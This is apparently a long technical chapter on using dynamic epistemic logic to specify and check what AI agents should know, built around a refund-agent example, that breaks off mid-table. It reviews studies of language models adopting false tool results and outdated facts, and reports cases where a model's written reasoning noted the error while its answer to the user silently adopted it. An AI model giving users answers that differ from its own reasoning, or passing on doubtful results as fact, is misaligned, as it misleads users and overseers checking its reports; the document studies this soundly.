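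An agent could also be cautious if it knew that it might be missing something. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, show that standard awareness logics cannot express this without naming a particular fact. They add quantifiers to allow a formula meaning "*a* knows that there is some fact it is unaware of". With these quantifiers, no program can decide for every formula whether it is a law of the logic. A simpler precaution for the refund agent is to hold the payment whenever the interpreter cannot translate a message.

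### A norm or a description

How much these mismatches matter depends on what the specification is for. On one view it is a norm, and any deviation is the agent's error, just as a wrong sum is an error even if the person adding is bad at arithmetic. If *a* receives the result "in transit" and pays the refund anyway, the shop loses money whether *a* overlooked the result, forgot it or reasoned badly. If the specification were relaxed to fit *a*'s weaknesses, it would no longer count that payment as an error.

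The opposing view is that a norm should be achievable. In *Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics*, Klassen (2015) argues that a theory meant to specify the behaviour of intelligent agents should set more realistic guidelines for their reasoning. Every agent fails to draw infinitely many of the conclusions its information supports. An audit that checked for all of them would flag every run, even the careful ones, so it would not help the designer decide what to fix.

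Defenders of the norm can reply that the shop only needs to check a few formulas at a few moments, such as K_a(r ∧ e) just before a payment. With four worlds, the program can work out the answer itself, so the guard works even if the language model is not omniscient.

That answers the objection about infinitely many conclusions, but not the one about memory. If compaction has removed the eligibility result from *a*'s context, *a* cannot know e, however well it reasons. The program discarded the result, so a designer who blamed the language model would improve the wrong component. The designer therefore needs to compare *a*'s behaviour with the context as well as with the trace.

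The idealised standard is also more useful for detecting some errors than others. An agent with perfect memory, attention and reasoning knows every plain fact that a weaker agent knows from the same truthful results. So if *a* states that the parcel has arrived and even the ideal agent would not know this, the statement is unsupported, whatever the limits of *a*'s memory or reasoning.

When *a* fails to state or use something that the ideal agent would know, it is less clear whether *a* has made an error. A reasonable minimum is a belief base containing only what is explicit in *a*'s current context. If the context contains "eligible" and *a* tells the customer it has no information about eligibility, *a* falls below that minimum. If e follows only from the shop's policy, the designer must decide whether *a* should have inferred it.

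This asymmetry does not extend to claims about ignorance. After compaction, *a* may truthfully say that it does not know whether the item is eligible, even though it does know according to the specification based on the trace. The asymmetry also requires the epistemic model to include everything *a* legitimately knew at the start. If the language model learned in training that a certain carrier reports every delivery, and the designer left this out of the epistemic model, a check could flag a well-founded conclusion as unsupported.

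## How language models in fact update

After a hard update, an ideal agent knows whatever the tool returned. Researchers have measured how often actual language models accept a false result, give up a conclusion because someone withdrew one reason for it, or keep acting on a fact that has changed. Few of them had epistemic logic in mind, so matching their findings to its operators takes some interpretation. The models they tested date from September 2026 or earlier, many of them much earlier, and the rates may not hold for newer ones.

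### False tool results

*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) compared the answers that language models gave from memory with those they gave using tools. The two differed on 14% of questions for GPT-4o and on 83% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. To find out how a language model handles such a conflict, a researcher also has to control whether the tool is right.

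Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, did this with 14 language models and three tools. The agents used web search to answer factual questions, a second language model (the sub-agent) to summarise documents, and a code executor to do arithmetic. The researchers started from correct results and changed only the part that mattered for the answer. They measured two rates:

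- The *adoption rate* is how often the agent's final answer contains the false content that a tool returned.
- The *override rate* is the adoption rate on items that the language model answers correctly without the tool, in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool and task | False content | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, 418 questions | a plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
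| | the answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| | an invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent, 45 documents | a main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| | a false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor, 300 problems | numbers wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| | numbers wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible wrong answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, and the answer taken from another question was "11".

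Hard and soft updates both satisfy the Success postulate for any plain fact that the agent has not ruled out, so an agent using either would adopt every plausible answer, which doesn't match these rates. The language models accepted "11" much less often than a plausible name. Among the code results that were wrong by a factor of up to 2, they adopted 56% of those with the right sign but only 15% of those with the sign reversed. A probabilistic update comes closest to this pattern because it lets an agent discount a result that was very unlikely beforehand.

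The averages hide large differences. Adoption of plausible search answers ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83% for GPT-5.4-nano. With the code executor and the smaller errors, it ranged from 5% for Muse Glimmer to 60% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yang and colleagues also ran the plausible search condition once on 90 of the questions with four stronger language models:

| Language model | Adoption | Override |
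|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

The override rates here are lower than the average for the other 14, but the sample is small. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% interval runs from 14% to 55%.

A high override rate can be consistent with good judgement. Without search, the 14 language models answered only 55% of the questions correctly on average. An agent with that accuracy that cannot tell which of its answers are right should follow any search tool that is right more often. Yang and colleagues made every result in these conditions false, so their rates measure how harmful misplaced trust is, not how often it occurs in practice.

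Some overrides are harder to defend. All 14 language models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after seeing the altered search results. The override rate was nearly the same for questions whose answers never change (54%) as for those whose answers change quickly (56%), although a sensible agent would rely on search mainly for facts that change.

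The refund guard depends on two lookups. Yang and colleagues tested a comparable case with tasks that required one fact and one calculation. Six language models solved more than 98% of these tasks when the tools returned correct results, and between 20% and 26% when both tools returned false ones.

How a result reaches an agent can matter as much as its content. Six language models adopted 40% of the false numbers when these came from a code executor, but only 2% when the user supplied the same output. The channel is not the only possible explanation, because the agents may have done the arithmetic themselves when they had no tool to call. Still, the difference resembles what Romanchuk and Bondar call semantic laundering, in which a claim is given more weight because it passed through a tool interface. However, the agents adopted search results and summaries about as often from the user as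 from a tool.

### The right value in the reasoning, the wrong one in the answer

Yang and colleagues also examined what language models wrote before giving a false answer. Two versions of Qwen3 provide their full reasoning. When they adopted a false number from the code executor, the smaller model had noted a problem with the result in 88% of cases and the larger in 96%. The smaller had mentioned the correct value in 73% of cases and the larger in 64%, though mentioning a value does not mean endorsing it. The smaller model warned the user in none of its 355 such runs, and the larger in 12 of 173.

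The rates were much lower for two versions of GPT-5.4, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit such remarks. Across all 14 models, about 4% of the answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in about half its search cases, the figure was 1.5%.

These runs matter for conformance because an agent's written reasoning can differ from what it tells the user. Someone checking only the reasoning could conclude that the agent had rejected the false number.

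Agents also tended to make more tool calls when the results were false, especially with the code executor. Repeating a calculation did not help, because the researchers multiplied every number by the same factor each time. The new result was not independent evidence, just as a second lookup of the same stored record would not be.

### What reduced the errors

Yang and colleagues tested three added instructions on six of the language models. The table shows the adoption rate for plausible false results, with accuracy on correct results in brackets.

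| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| compare results with what you already know | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| report conflicts to the user | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

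The instruction to compare appears to work best for search, partly because it changes which questions are counted. With this instruction, GPT-5.4-mini encountered the false answer on 85 more questions and rejected it on most of them. Its adoption rate fell by 16 points overall, but by only 3 points on the questions counted in both conditions. The instruction to verify reduced adoption with all three tools without lowering accuracy on correct results.

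Labelling sources is a more direct test of whether a language model can treat one source as softer than another. When a search result was labelled low-reliability and the instructions said to take labels into account, average adoption was still 70%, compared with 75% without a label. A label in the context is therefore not enough to make an update soft, so the program has to apply the soft update in the specification and let the guard enforce it.

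Further training three language models to prefer answers that resisted false results lowered their adoption of those results by only 4.7 points at most. A simple classifier could distinguish correct from false code results almost perfectly using the models' internal activations, so the models had the relevant information. Adjusting those activations reduced adoption of false results, but strong adjustments also made the models less accurate when the tool was right.

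### Trusting the tool whether or not it is right

An agent can resist false results by distrusting every tool, which would make it useless for lookups. To detect this, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, recorded each language model's answers to 542 factual questions without a tool, and then gave it a correct or an incorrect tool result. They tested language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all of them about two years old. The four with instruction training did the following:

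| Own answer | Tool result | What the language models did | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | kept their own answer | 7–17% |
| incorrect | correct | followed the tool | 86–93% |
| incorrect | incorrect | repeated the tool result | 78–86% |

This is close to the behaviour that Success requires, because the tool's result nearly always replaces the model's own answer. A later Llama with 70 billion parameters kept its correct answer in 21% of cases. Annotators read 120 of the responses to incorrect results and found none that acknowledged the disagreement.

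Fine-tuning sometimes improved the models' judgement. Llama and Gemma kept 14 and 17 percentage points more of their correct answers, with no detectable drop in how often they followed correct tool results. Mistral kept 42 points more of its correct answers but followed correct results 28 points less often, so it had mostly learned to reject the tool's results. Qwen became more likely to follow the tool whether it was right or wrong.

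Varlamov and colleagues also tested tool errors. A failed lookup deletes no worlds, so an agent that knew the answer before the call should still know it afterwards. But after a "service unavailable" error, Llama fell back on its own correct answer in only 9% of cases, compared with 35% after a "permission denied" error. Some of this caution may be reasonable, because the researchers had required a best guess in the test without a tool, so some of its correct answers may have been lucky.

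### Results that make an agent worse off

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that receive misleading tool results with agents that receive none. The instructions, available actions and procedure stayed the same, and only the tool's output changed. The scores below range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely an agent's answers match the correct ones on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

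| What the search tool returned | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| the requested evidence | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| nothing | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| paragraphs from other pages | 4.7 | 2.8 |

The last row is surprising if agents update as the logic specifies. The paragraphs were about other subjects, so if the interpreter translated them correctly, they would delete no worlds that matter for the question, and an ideal agent would do at least as well as it does with no result. The scores do not separate wrong answers from refusals, so some agents may have become too cautious rather than adopting something false.

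In another version of the experiment, the first result was misleading but later searches could return correct evidence. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 39.1, close to its score with correct evidence throughout. An agent can recover in this way after a soft update but not after a hard one. These language models are old, but the comparison with no result would be useful for newer ones too.

Tools can also be wrong without anyone altering them. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions about images with tools such as text recognition and object detection. The agent had to give its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. Its answer changed from wrong to right after 11.8% of calls and from right to wrong after 9.9%. The other 78.3% of calls did not change whether the answer was correct.

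In a sample of 309 calls where the tool was wrong and the agent had been right, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 (14%). Liu and colleagues call this a rough estimate because two rounds of automatic annotation disagreed on 35% of the sample. In a controlled test, the agent received, instead of a detector's output, text denying that a visible object was present. It then gave a probability of 0.14 that the object was visible, compared with 0.99 after a truthful report. Instructing the agent to distrust results that contradict the image raised the probability to only 0.46. Many natural tool errors are probably irrelevant to the question, which would explain why they change fewer answers.

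### Errors that a specification would forbid or cause

Suppose the warehouse tool wrongly outputs "arrived", and the refund agent tells the customer that the return has arrived. Whether this violates the specification depends on how the designer classified the tool.

| What the agent does | Hard update | Soft update | Known error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| states the false result as a known fact | conforms | violation | violation |
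| says the result is likely but unconfirmed | understatement | conforms | depends on the probabilities |
| states that the result is false | violation | violation | depends on the probabilities |
| loses a correct answer after an irrelevant result | violation | violation | violation |

If the specification uses hard updates, a monitor would approve agents that pass on false results and flag those that reject them. In the code experiment, Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 8% of the false numbers and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60%, so the monitor would have flagged Gemini far more often. Training a language model to conform to such a specification would teach it to trust faulty tools.

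With soft updates, the false result cannot satisfy the refund guard. But the specification still requires *a* to believe the result, so an agent that correctly doubts it violates the specification. Only the probabilistic version can allow that doubt.

The designer could also build the initial epistemic model to include what the language model already knows. A false result about Laika would then eliminate every world, and the program's check for an empty epistemic model would catch it. But the designer would need to know in advance which of the language model's answers are reliable, and only about half of its answers to the search questions were correct.

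### Withdrawing one reason for a conclusion

Suppose the warehouse and the carrier both report that the parcel has arrived, and the carrier then withdraws its report. The warehouse's report still stands, so *a* should still believe that the parcel has arrived. None of the updates described so far withdraws information, but a program can get the same effect by replaying the trace without the carrier's report. In belief revision theory, removing a belief without adding its negation is called *contraction*.

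In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open-weight language models on this kind of problem. In the simplest task, the language model must choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. The language model is told that candidate B has priority, and it chooses B. The researchers then withdraw that statement. B is still the right choice only if B also has the highest score.

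All ten language models answered the initial question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same. A short written explanation before the answer raised the second figure to 74.5%. Two sets of logic problems showed the same pattern. On a set about tracking changes over time, however, the models did better when the answer should stay the same (64.5%) than when it should change (56.4%), and with a written explanation both figures were about 80%.

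The language models often withdrew the conclusion along with the reason. In some written explanations, they seemed to read "the priority no longer applies" as "this candidate is not eligible" and compared only the other two candidates. An interpreter built on a language model could make the same mistake, which would put the error in the specification itself. Instructing the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy in the unchanged cases by only 3 points on average.

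### Facts that have changed

A message can imply that an earlier fact no longer holds without mentioning that fact. If a customer first writes that the parcel is waiting in the hall and later mentions being back from the post office, the parcel is probably on its way. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes 400 such scenarios, with the two relevant conversations placed in long histories of unrelated ones. In half, both messages concern the same fact, as when someone who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the change follows indirectly, as when someone who cycles to work breaks a leg.

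Each scenario had three questions. In the table, the first percentage is for changes to the same fact and the second is for indirect changes.

| Question | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks about the old fact | "Does the user still commute by cycling?" | 92%, 69% | 35%, 9% |
| takes the old fact for granted | a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day" | 30%, 14% | 2%, 2% |
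| depends on the new fact | a request for a commute plan | 71%, 55% | 29%, 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that a fact was outdated when asked directly, but often accepted the outdated fact when a question assumed it. A refund agent with this weakness might accept that a parcel has arrived when a customer asks, "Since my parcel has arrived, when will I get my money?" The refund guard would still block the payment, as long as the program treats such a question as a soft update at most.

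The specification might be wrong about indirect changes in the same way as the language model. If the designer did not include a postcondition that a broken leg prevents cycling, the old fact that a person cycles remains true in every world after they break a leg. A language model can use its general knowledge to infer that the person no longer cycles, though most of the models tested usually didn't.

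Using two versions of Qwen, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* that an outdated fact can also do harm when its correction is right beside it.

Dates can mislead a language model too. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models a current value from an authoritative source and an outdated note. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, never followed the note when it was presented plainly, but always followed it in the strongest version of the test, which made the note look newer than the current value. Dating the note even one day after the current value sharply increased how often it was followed. The larger models read the dates correctly and were more susceptible to being misled by them than the smallest one.

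Preferring the newer report is sensible when facts can change, and the lexicographic upgrade also gives priority to the latest message. The mistake was to trust a date written in the note. The trace records when each message arrived, so a program can order its updates without relying on dates in the text. It would still need a lookup to determine how old the information was when someone sent it.

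### Reasoning about what others know

A few researchers have used dynamic epistemic logic to write test problems for language models, beginning with Sileo and Lernould (2023) in *MindGames*. The best-known problem of this kind is the muddy children puzzle, in which each child can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least a certain number of children have muddy foreheads, then repeatedly asks which of them know whether their own is muddy.

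Suppose the father says that at least one child is muddy, and you see exactly one muddy forehead. In the first round, that child answers that they know whether they are muddy. If you were muddy too, that child would have seen your forehead and could not have been sure, so you are clean. In general, if k children are muddy and the father has announced that at least q are, the muddy children know in round k − q + 1 and the clean ones a round later.

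Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, compared this *symmetric* arrangement with an *asymmetric* one, in which each agent sees only a random selection of the others. The formula no longer works there, and someone who wants the answer has to track the possible worlds:

1. List the worlds that fit the initial announcement. With ten agents and a minimum of eight, there are 56.
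2. For each world, work out which agents would know their own status.
3. Delete every world in which these are not the agents who said that they knew.
4. Repeat the last two steps for each further round of answers.

The third step is a public announcement about what the agents know and do not know. A program can run the whole procedure almost instantly.

The researchers wrote 1,400 puzzles, half of each kind. Some used classic stories and others used new ones, such as one about gymnasts who know which of the others reached a final. The researchers asked for an answer only in a round where the agent could work out its own status, so "I don't know" was always wrong. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" cases. A perfect score is 1, and guessing between the two answers gives about 0.5.

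| Language model | Symmetric, classic | Symmetric, new | Asymmetric, classic | Asymmetric, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made almost no difference to how well the language models did on the symmetric puzzles, so they had not just memorised the classic versions. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models recognise a familiar structure and apply its solution, instead of working out what each agent knows. The evidence fits this explanation but does not establish it, because the asymmetric puzzles also require many more steps, and a model that tracked the worlds but made occasional mistakes would do worse on them too.

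The researchers left five other language models out of the main comparison because they scored between 46% and 52% on the symmetric muddy children puzzle. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 46%. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so a model that did not reason before replying could not work through the puzzle first. The low scores may therefore reflect the prompt format as much as the models' ability.

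Agents that use different tools are usually in an asymmetric position. If *a* reads the warehouse's record and *b* reads the eligibility record, each has to work out what the other's messages reveal about a record it cannot see. The refund case has far fewer worlds than these puzzles, so the scores do not predict how a language model would handle it. The scores also do not separate drawing no conclusion from drawing the wrong one. GPT-5-nano's score of 0.08 is lower than guessing would produce, so it must have often answered "I don't know" or been consistently wrong. An agent that draws no conclusion can make another lookup, but one that draws the wrong conclusion may approve a refund that the shop does not owe.

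## Computing what the specification implies

A designer can use a program to compute what *a* should know after a series of messages. This task is called model checking. The program takes an initial epistemic model with its actual world, a sequence of updates and a formula, and outputs whether the formula holds after the updates.

### The refund case, step by step

Suppose both agents see the result e, and *a* then calls the warehouse tool, which times out. The designer wants to confirm that *a* does not know r and that the guard blocks the refund. A program can do this in three steps:

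1. It applies the updates. The result e deletes worlds 10 and 00, and the timeout deletes nothing, so 11 and 01 remain.
2. It works out the truth value of each part of the formula at each remaining world, starting with the shortest parts.
3. It reads off the value of the whole formula at the actual world, 01.

| Part of the formula | At 11 | At 01 |
|---|---|---|
| r | true | false |
| K_a r | false | false |
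| ¬K_a r | true | true |
| r ∧ e | true | false |
| K_a(r ∧ e) | false | false |

The third row confirms that *a* does not know r, and the last that the guard blocks the refund.

Nested claims work the same way. Suppose *a* tries again and reads "in transit", while *b* knows only that *a* may have looked. Product update with the events *arrived*, *transit* and *nothing* gives four pairs, and *b* cannot tell any of them apart.

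| Pair | Pairs *a* considers possible | Does *a* know whether r? | Does *b* know that *a* knows whether r? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (11, arrived) | only this one | yes | no |
| (01, transit) | only this one | yes | no |
| (11, nothing) | both pairs with *nothing* | no | no |
| (01, nothing) | both pairs with *nothing* | no | no |

The program fills in the third column first. The last column is "no" in every row because *b* considers all four pairs possible and the third column contains a "no".

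A program can also get this answer without building the pairs. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Aucher and Schwarzentruber, 2013) gives a recursive procedure that keeps the original epistemic model and a list of the events so far. To check what *b* knows at (01, transit), the procedure goes through the worlds that *b* links to 01 and, for each, the events that *b* cannot tell from *transit*. It skips combinations where the event's precondition fails and checks the rest of the formula at the others. At (11, nothing), *a* does not know whether r, so the procedure returns "false" and stops. It needs little memory but may repeat checks many times.

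These results are theorems about the specification, and they hold for the actual events if the program classified each one correctly, for example by treating the timeout as a timeout. If the interpreter misread "delivered to a neighbour" as r, the model checker would still correctly compute that *a* knows r according to the specification. The results also don't determine what the language model does, and it might promise the customer a refund anyway. If a hook enforces the guard, the program will block the payment, but the model will still have made a false promise.

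### How the cost grows

Checking is one of three questions a designer might ask, and the other two are harder.

| Question | Permitted updates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does this formula hold in this epistemic model? | announcements | polynomial time |
| | event models | PSPACE-complete |
| Does any epistemic model satisfy this formula? | announcements | PSPACE-complete |
| | event models | NEXPTIME-complete |
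| Can any sequence of these events achieve this goal? | announcements | decidable |
| | event models | undecidable |

Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Announcements take little computation because they only delete worlds, so the epistemic model never grows. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time method can solve it.

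Aucher and Schwarzentruber proved the PSPACE result for event models and called it surprising. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (de Haan and van de Pol, 2018) shows that the problem remains as hard with two agents, equivalence relations and no postconditions. It also proves hardness for a restricted setting with two agents and only three facts, the same number of facts as in the refund case (r, e and m).

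The events make the computation difficult, because every lookup by *a* doubles the number of pairs if *b* is unsure whether it happened. Starting from four worlds, 20 lookups of r and e produce more than four million pairs. Most are duplicates, which match another pair in the facts and in what everyone knows at every level of nesting. Merging the duplicates leaves 16 pairs, one for each combination of a world, whether *a* has learned r's value and whether *a* has learned e's.

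Merging does not always keep the epistemic model small. Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, describe someone who has left a car's lights on and can repeatedly tell one friend, tell the other, or go and turn the lights off. Neither friend can always tell which action was taken. Repeating the actions can add ever deeper levels of knowledge about knowledge, so the model has no maximum size even after merging. Acknowledgements between *a* and *b* over an unreliable channel have a similar effect.

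The refund guard is much easier to check than the worst case because it concerns only what *a* knows about plain facts. If the preconditions and postconditions also involve only plain facts, the program can evaluate the guard from a list of the combinations of facts that *a* considers possible. With k facts, that list has at most 2^k entries. A rule about what *b* knows about *a*'s knowledge needs the larger model.

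### Listing the worlds

Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible worlds, so k facts give up to 2^k worlds. A shop with ten open orders and two facts about each has 20 facts, which give up to just over a million worlds. If no rule or message connects the orders, the designer can avoid this growth by using ten separate epistemic models with at most four worlds each.

DEMO, a program that van Eijck (2004) presented in *Dynamic Epistemic Modelling*, lists every world explicitly. One of its examples starts almost like the refund case, with two unknown facts, p and q, and four worlds, but it has three agents. Agent *a* asks whether p is true and receives the answer "yes". The others hear the question but do not see whether an answer comes. The new epistemic model has six worlds: the original four, in case no answer came, and the two where p is true, in case one did. DEMO then evaluates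 "*b* knows that *a* does not know q" as true and "*b* knows that *a* does not know p" as false.

If *b* then receives the same message separately, the model has ten worlds. Both agents know p, but neither knows that the other does. A public announcement of p would have left two worlds. DEMO merges duplicate worlds automatically, so sending *a* the same message twice leaves the same six worlds as sending it once.

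### Encoding the worlds

*New Directions in Model Checking Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Gattinger, 2018) describes SMCDEL, which avoids listing the worlds. Its input is the facts, a law that every possible world must satisfy, and the facts each agent can observe. An agent cannot tell two worlds apart if they agree on everything it observes. An announcement adds a condition to the law, and an event model adds new facts that record which event occurred.

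SMCDEL translates statements about knowledge into ordinary logic. Agent *a* knows φ if the law implies φ for every combination of values of the facts that *a* cannot observe. At the start of the refund case, *a* observes neither fact and the law allows every combination of values. After the result e, the law is e. The guard K_a(r ∧ e) therefore becomes "for all values of r and e, if e is true then r ∧ e is true". This is false because e can be true while r is false, so the guard blocks the refund.

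The program stores the law and these conditions as binary decision diagrams. Each diagram tests one fact at a time and branches on the answer until it reaches "true" or "false". Branches that continue in the same way share the rest of the diagram, so a small diagram can represent a very large number of worlds.

Mulhern, in *Epistemic Logic with SMCDEL*, introduces the input format. The variation of the refund case in which *a* reads the warehouse's record and *b* reads the eligibility record takes a few lines, with 1 for r and 2 for e:

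```
VARS 1, 2
LAW Top
OBS a: 1
    b: 2
VALID? b knows that (a knows whether 1)
WHERE? < ! 2 > a knows that (1 & 2)
```

`LAW Top` permits all four worlds. The first query checks whether, in every world, *b* knows that *a* knows whether the return has arrived, and the answer is yes. The second finds the worlds where e is true and announcing e would satisfy the guard, and only 11 qualifies.

Gattinger measured SMCDEL's speed on logic puzzles. For the muddy children puzzle with 12 children, a general version of SMCDEL took about 15 seconds, compared with 200 seconds for DEMO-S5, a variant of DEMO. In another puzzle, each logician in a group knows only whether they want a beer themselves, and they have to work out whether everyone does. With 400 logicians there are 2^400 possible worlds, but SMCDEL took less than three seconds.

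A third puzzle shows a weakness that matters for agents. A group of cryptographers wants to find out whether one of them paid for dinner, but not which one. Each makes an announcement based on coin tosses shared with their neighbours.

| Cryptographers | One combined announcement | Separate announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| 10 | 0.14 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| 15 | 0.14 seconds | 26.92 seconds |
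| 80 | 0.19 seconds | not reported |

MCTK, a model checker for a logic that represents time explicitly, took 0.09 seconds for 15 cryptographers and 38 seconds for 80. Gattinger concludes that such tools are faster for long sequences of events, and an agent's trace is such a sequence. But part of SMCDEL's slowdown probably comes from checking both possible contents of every announcement, which gives 32,768 combinations for 15 cryptographers. A recorded run contains the result each tool returned, so a program checking it would not have to consider the alternatives.

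SMCDEL can also check what a message reveals to outsiders. In the Russian cards problem, two players must tell each other their cards through public announcements without revealing any card to a third player. SMCDEL tested 1,290 candidate announcements and found the 102 safe ones in 1.6 seconds. A shop could check in the same way whether messages in a shared log reveal a customer's details to an agent that should not have them.

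Checking can still be hard in the worst case with this encoding. Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025) proved in *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* that checking with these diagrams is PSPACE-complete even without any updates. This is consistent with the polynomial-time result for listed worlds, because that time is measured against the length of the list, which can be exponentially longer than the diagram. They recommend writing the specification directly in the compact form so the program never has to create the list.

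The order in which a diagram tests the facts can greatly affect its size. Suppose the condition is that at least one of n orders has arrived and is eligible. A diagram that tests all the arrivals before the eligibilities needs at least 2^(n+1) nodes, or about two million for 20 orders. If it tests each order's two facts together, 42 nodes are enough for the same 20 orders.

### Conflicting rules and possible plans

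Checking satisfiability, the second question in the complexity table, helps a designer find rules that can never be met, such as one that requires *a* to know a Moore sentence. Aucher and Schwarzentruber proved that satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete for the language with event models, including a choice between events. Roughly, even a program that always guessed correctly could need exponential time to confirm its guess. Rewriting a formula with the reduction axioms doesn't avoid this difficulty, because it can make the formula exponentially longer.

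The third question is called planning. A designer can use planning to find a way to reach a goal or to test for failures. To test for a failure, the designer makes it the goal, such as "*b* has paid and *a* does not know that the return has arrived", and asks whether any sequence of events leads to it.

Bolander and Andersen proved that no program can decide, for every planning problem of this kind, whether a plan exists. They showed how to turn any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into a planning problem. Each world represents one cell of the machine's tape, the agents' links connect neighbouring cells, and each event carries out one step of the computation. The planning problem has a solution exactly when the machine eventually halts, and no program can decide for every machine whether it halts. A search through longer and longer sequences of events will find a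 plan if there is one, but it may run forever if there isn't.

*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) shows that with two or more agents, planning is undecidable even if events change no facts and their preconditions contain no nested knowledge operators. A payment event with the precondition K_a(r ∧ e) already belongs to an undecidable class. Planning is decidable if preconditions and postconditions mention only plain facts. If there are also no postconditions, exponential memory is enough, according to *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (Bolander et al.).

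A designer can also limit the length of a run. With five possible events and at most six steps, there are 19,530 sequences, and a program can check them all. The result then covers only runs of up to six steps.

### Checking ordinary programs

Prices and dates are awkward to represent as yes-or-no facts. In *Program Semantics and Verification Technique for AI-centred Programs*, Rajaona, Boureanu and colleagues verify what agents know before and after a program runs, and the program's variables can be numbers. The designer states which agents can see each variable. Their method translates a claim about knowledge into a formula without knowledge operators and passes it to an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy the formula.

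Suppose the payment service computes `open := (days <= 30)`, where `days` is the number of days since delivery. Agent *a* can see `open` but not `days`. If `open` is true, *a* knows that at most 30 days have passed, because this holds for every value of `days` that fits what *a* sees. But *a* does not know that at most 14 days have passed, and a solver could return `days = 20` as a counterexample.

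Rajaona and colleagues also tested their method on the dining cryptographers problem. Their hardest formula took 0.05 seconds for ten cryptographers and 31 seconds for 50, but exceeded the ten-minute limit for 100. Three simpler formulas took at most 1.3 seconds for 200 cryptographers with the same solver. The method also solved a birthday puzzle in which two people reason about each other's knowledge.

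The method does not support loops or complex private messages. A designer could use it to check the payment service's code, but would have to write out the agent's loop as a fixed number of rounds.

### Proofs that cover every epistemic model

A model checker tests whether a formula holds in one epistemic model, while a proof can show that a contract such as [!e]K_a e holds in every epistemic model. A second program can check the proof, so readers don't have to trust the program that found it.

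Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi developed a proof system for event models in 2026. It represents each world by a group of formulas and adds another group for the same world after each sequence of events under consideration. Its proofs can therefore handle updates directly instead of first removing them with reduction axioms.

Two properties of the system make proof search easier. All its logical rules are invertible, meaning that if a rule's conclusion is provable, so are its premises. A program working backwards from a contract therefore never has to undo a step because it chose the wrong rule. The system also does not need the cut rule, which lets a proof use an intermediate lemma, so the program never has to guess a lemma. An earlier system by Liu and Sano, which does use reduction axioms, still needs the cut rule in some proofs when the agents' relations are equivalence relations.

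If a contract depends on the shop's own assumptions, its proof must state them. For the carrier's tracking tool, a proof of [!d]K_a r must include the assumption that *a* knows d → r. The shop can then check its delivery records to see whether d → r is true.

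## Checking a run from its recorded events

A model checker computes what *a* should know after a series of updates. Checking whether an agent complied requires applying that computation to a recorded run. The trace alone is enough to check a rule such as "look up the order before paying", but checking a rule about knowledge also requires information about other runs that could have happened, because what *a* knew depends on them.

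### Two runs that look the same

Suppose the customer writes "it arrived", and *a* looks up the item, reads "eligible" and pays without checking the warehouse. This could happen in at least two ways:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
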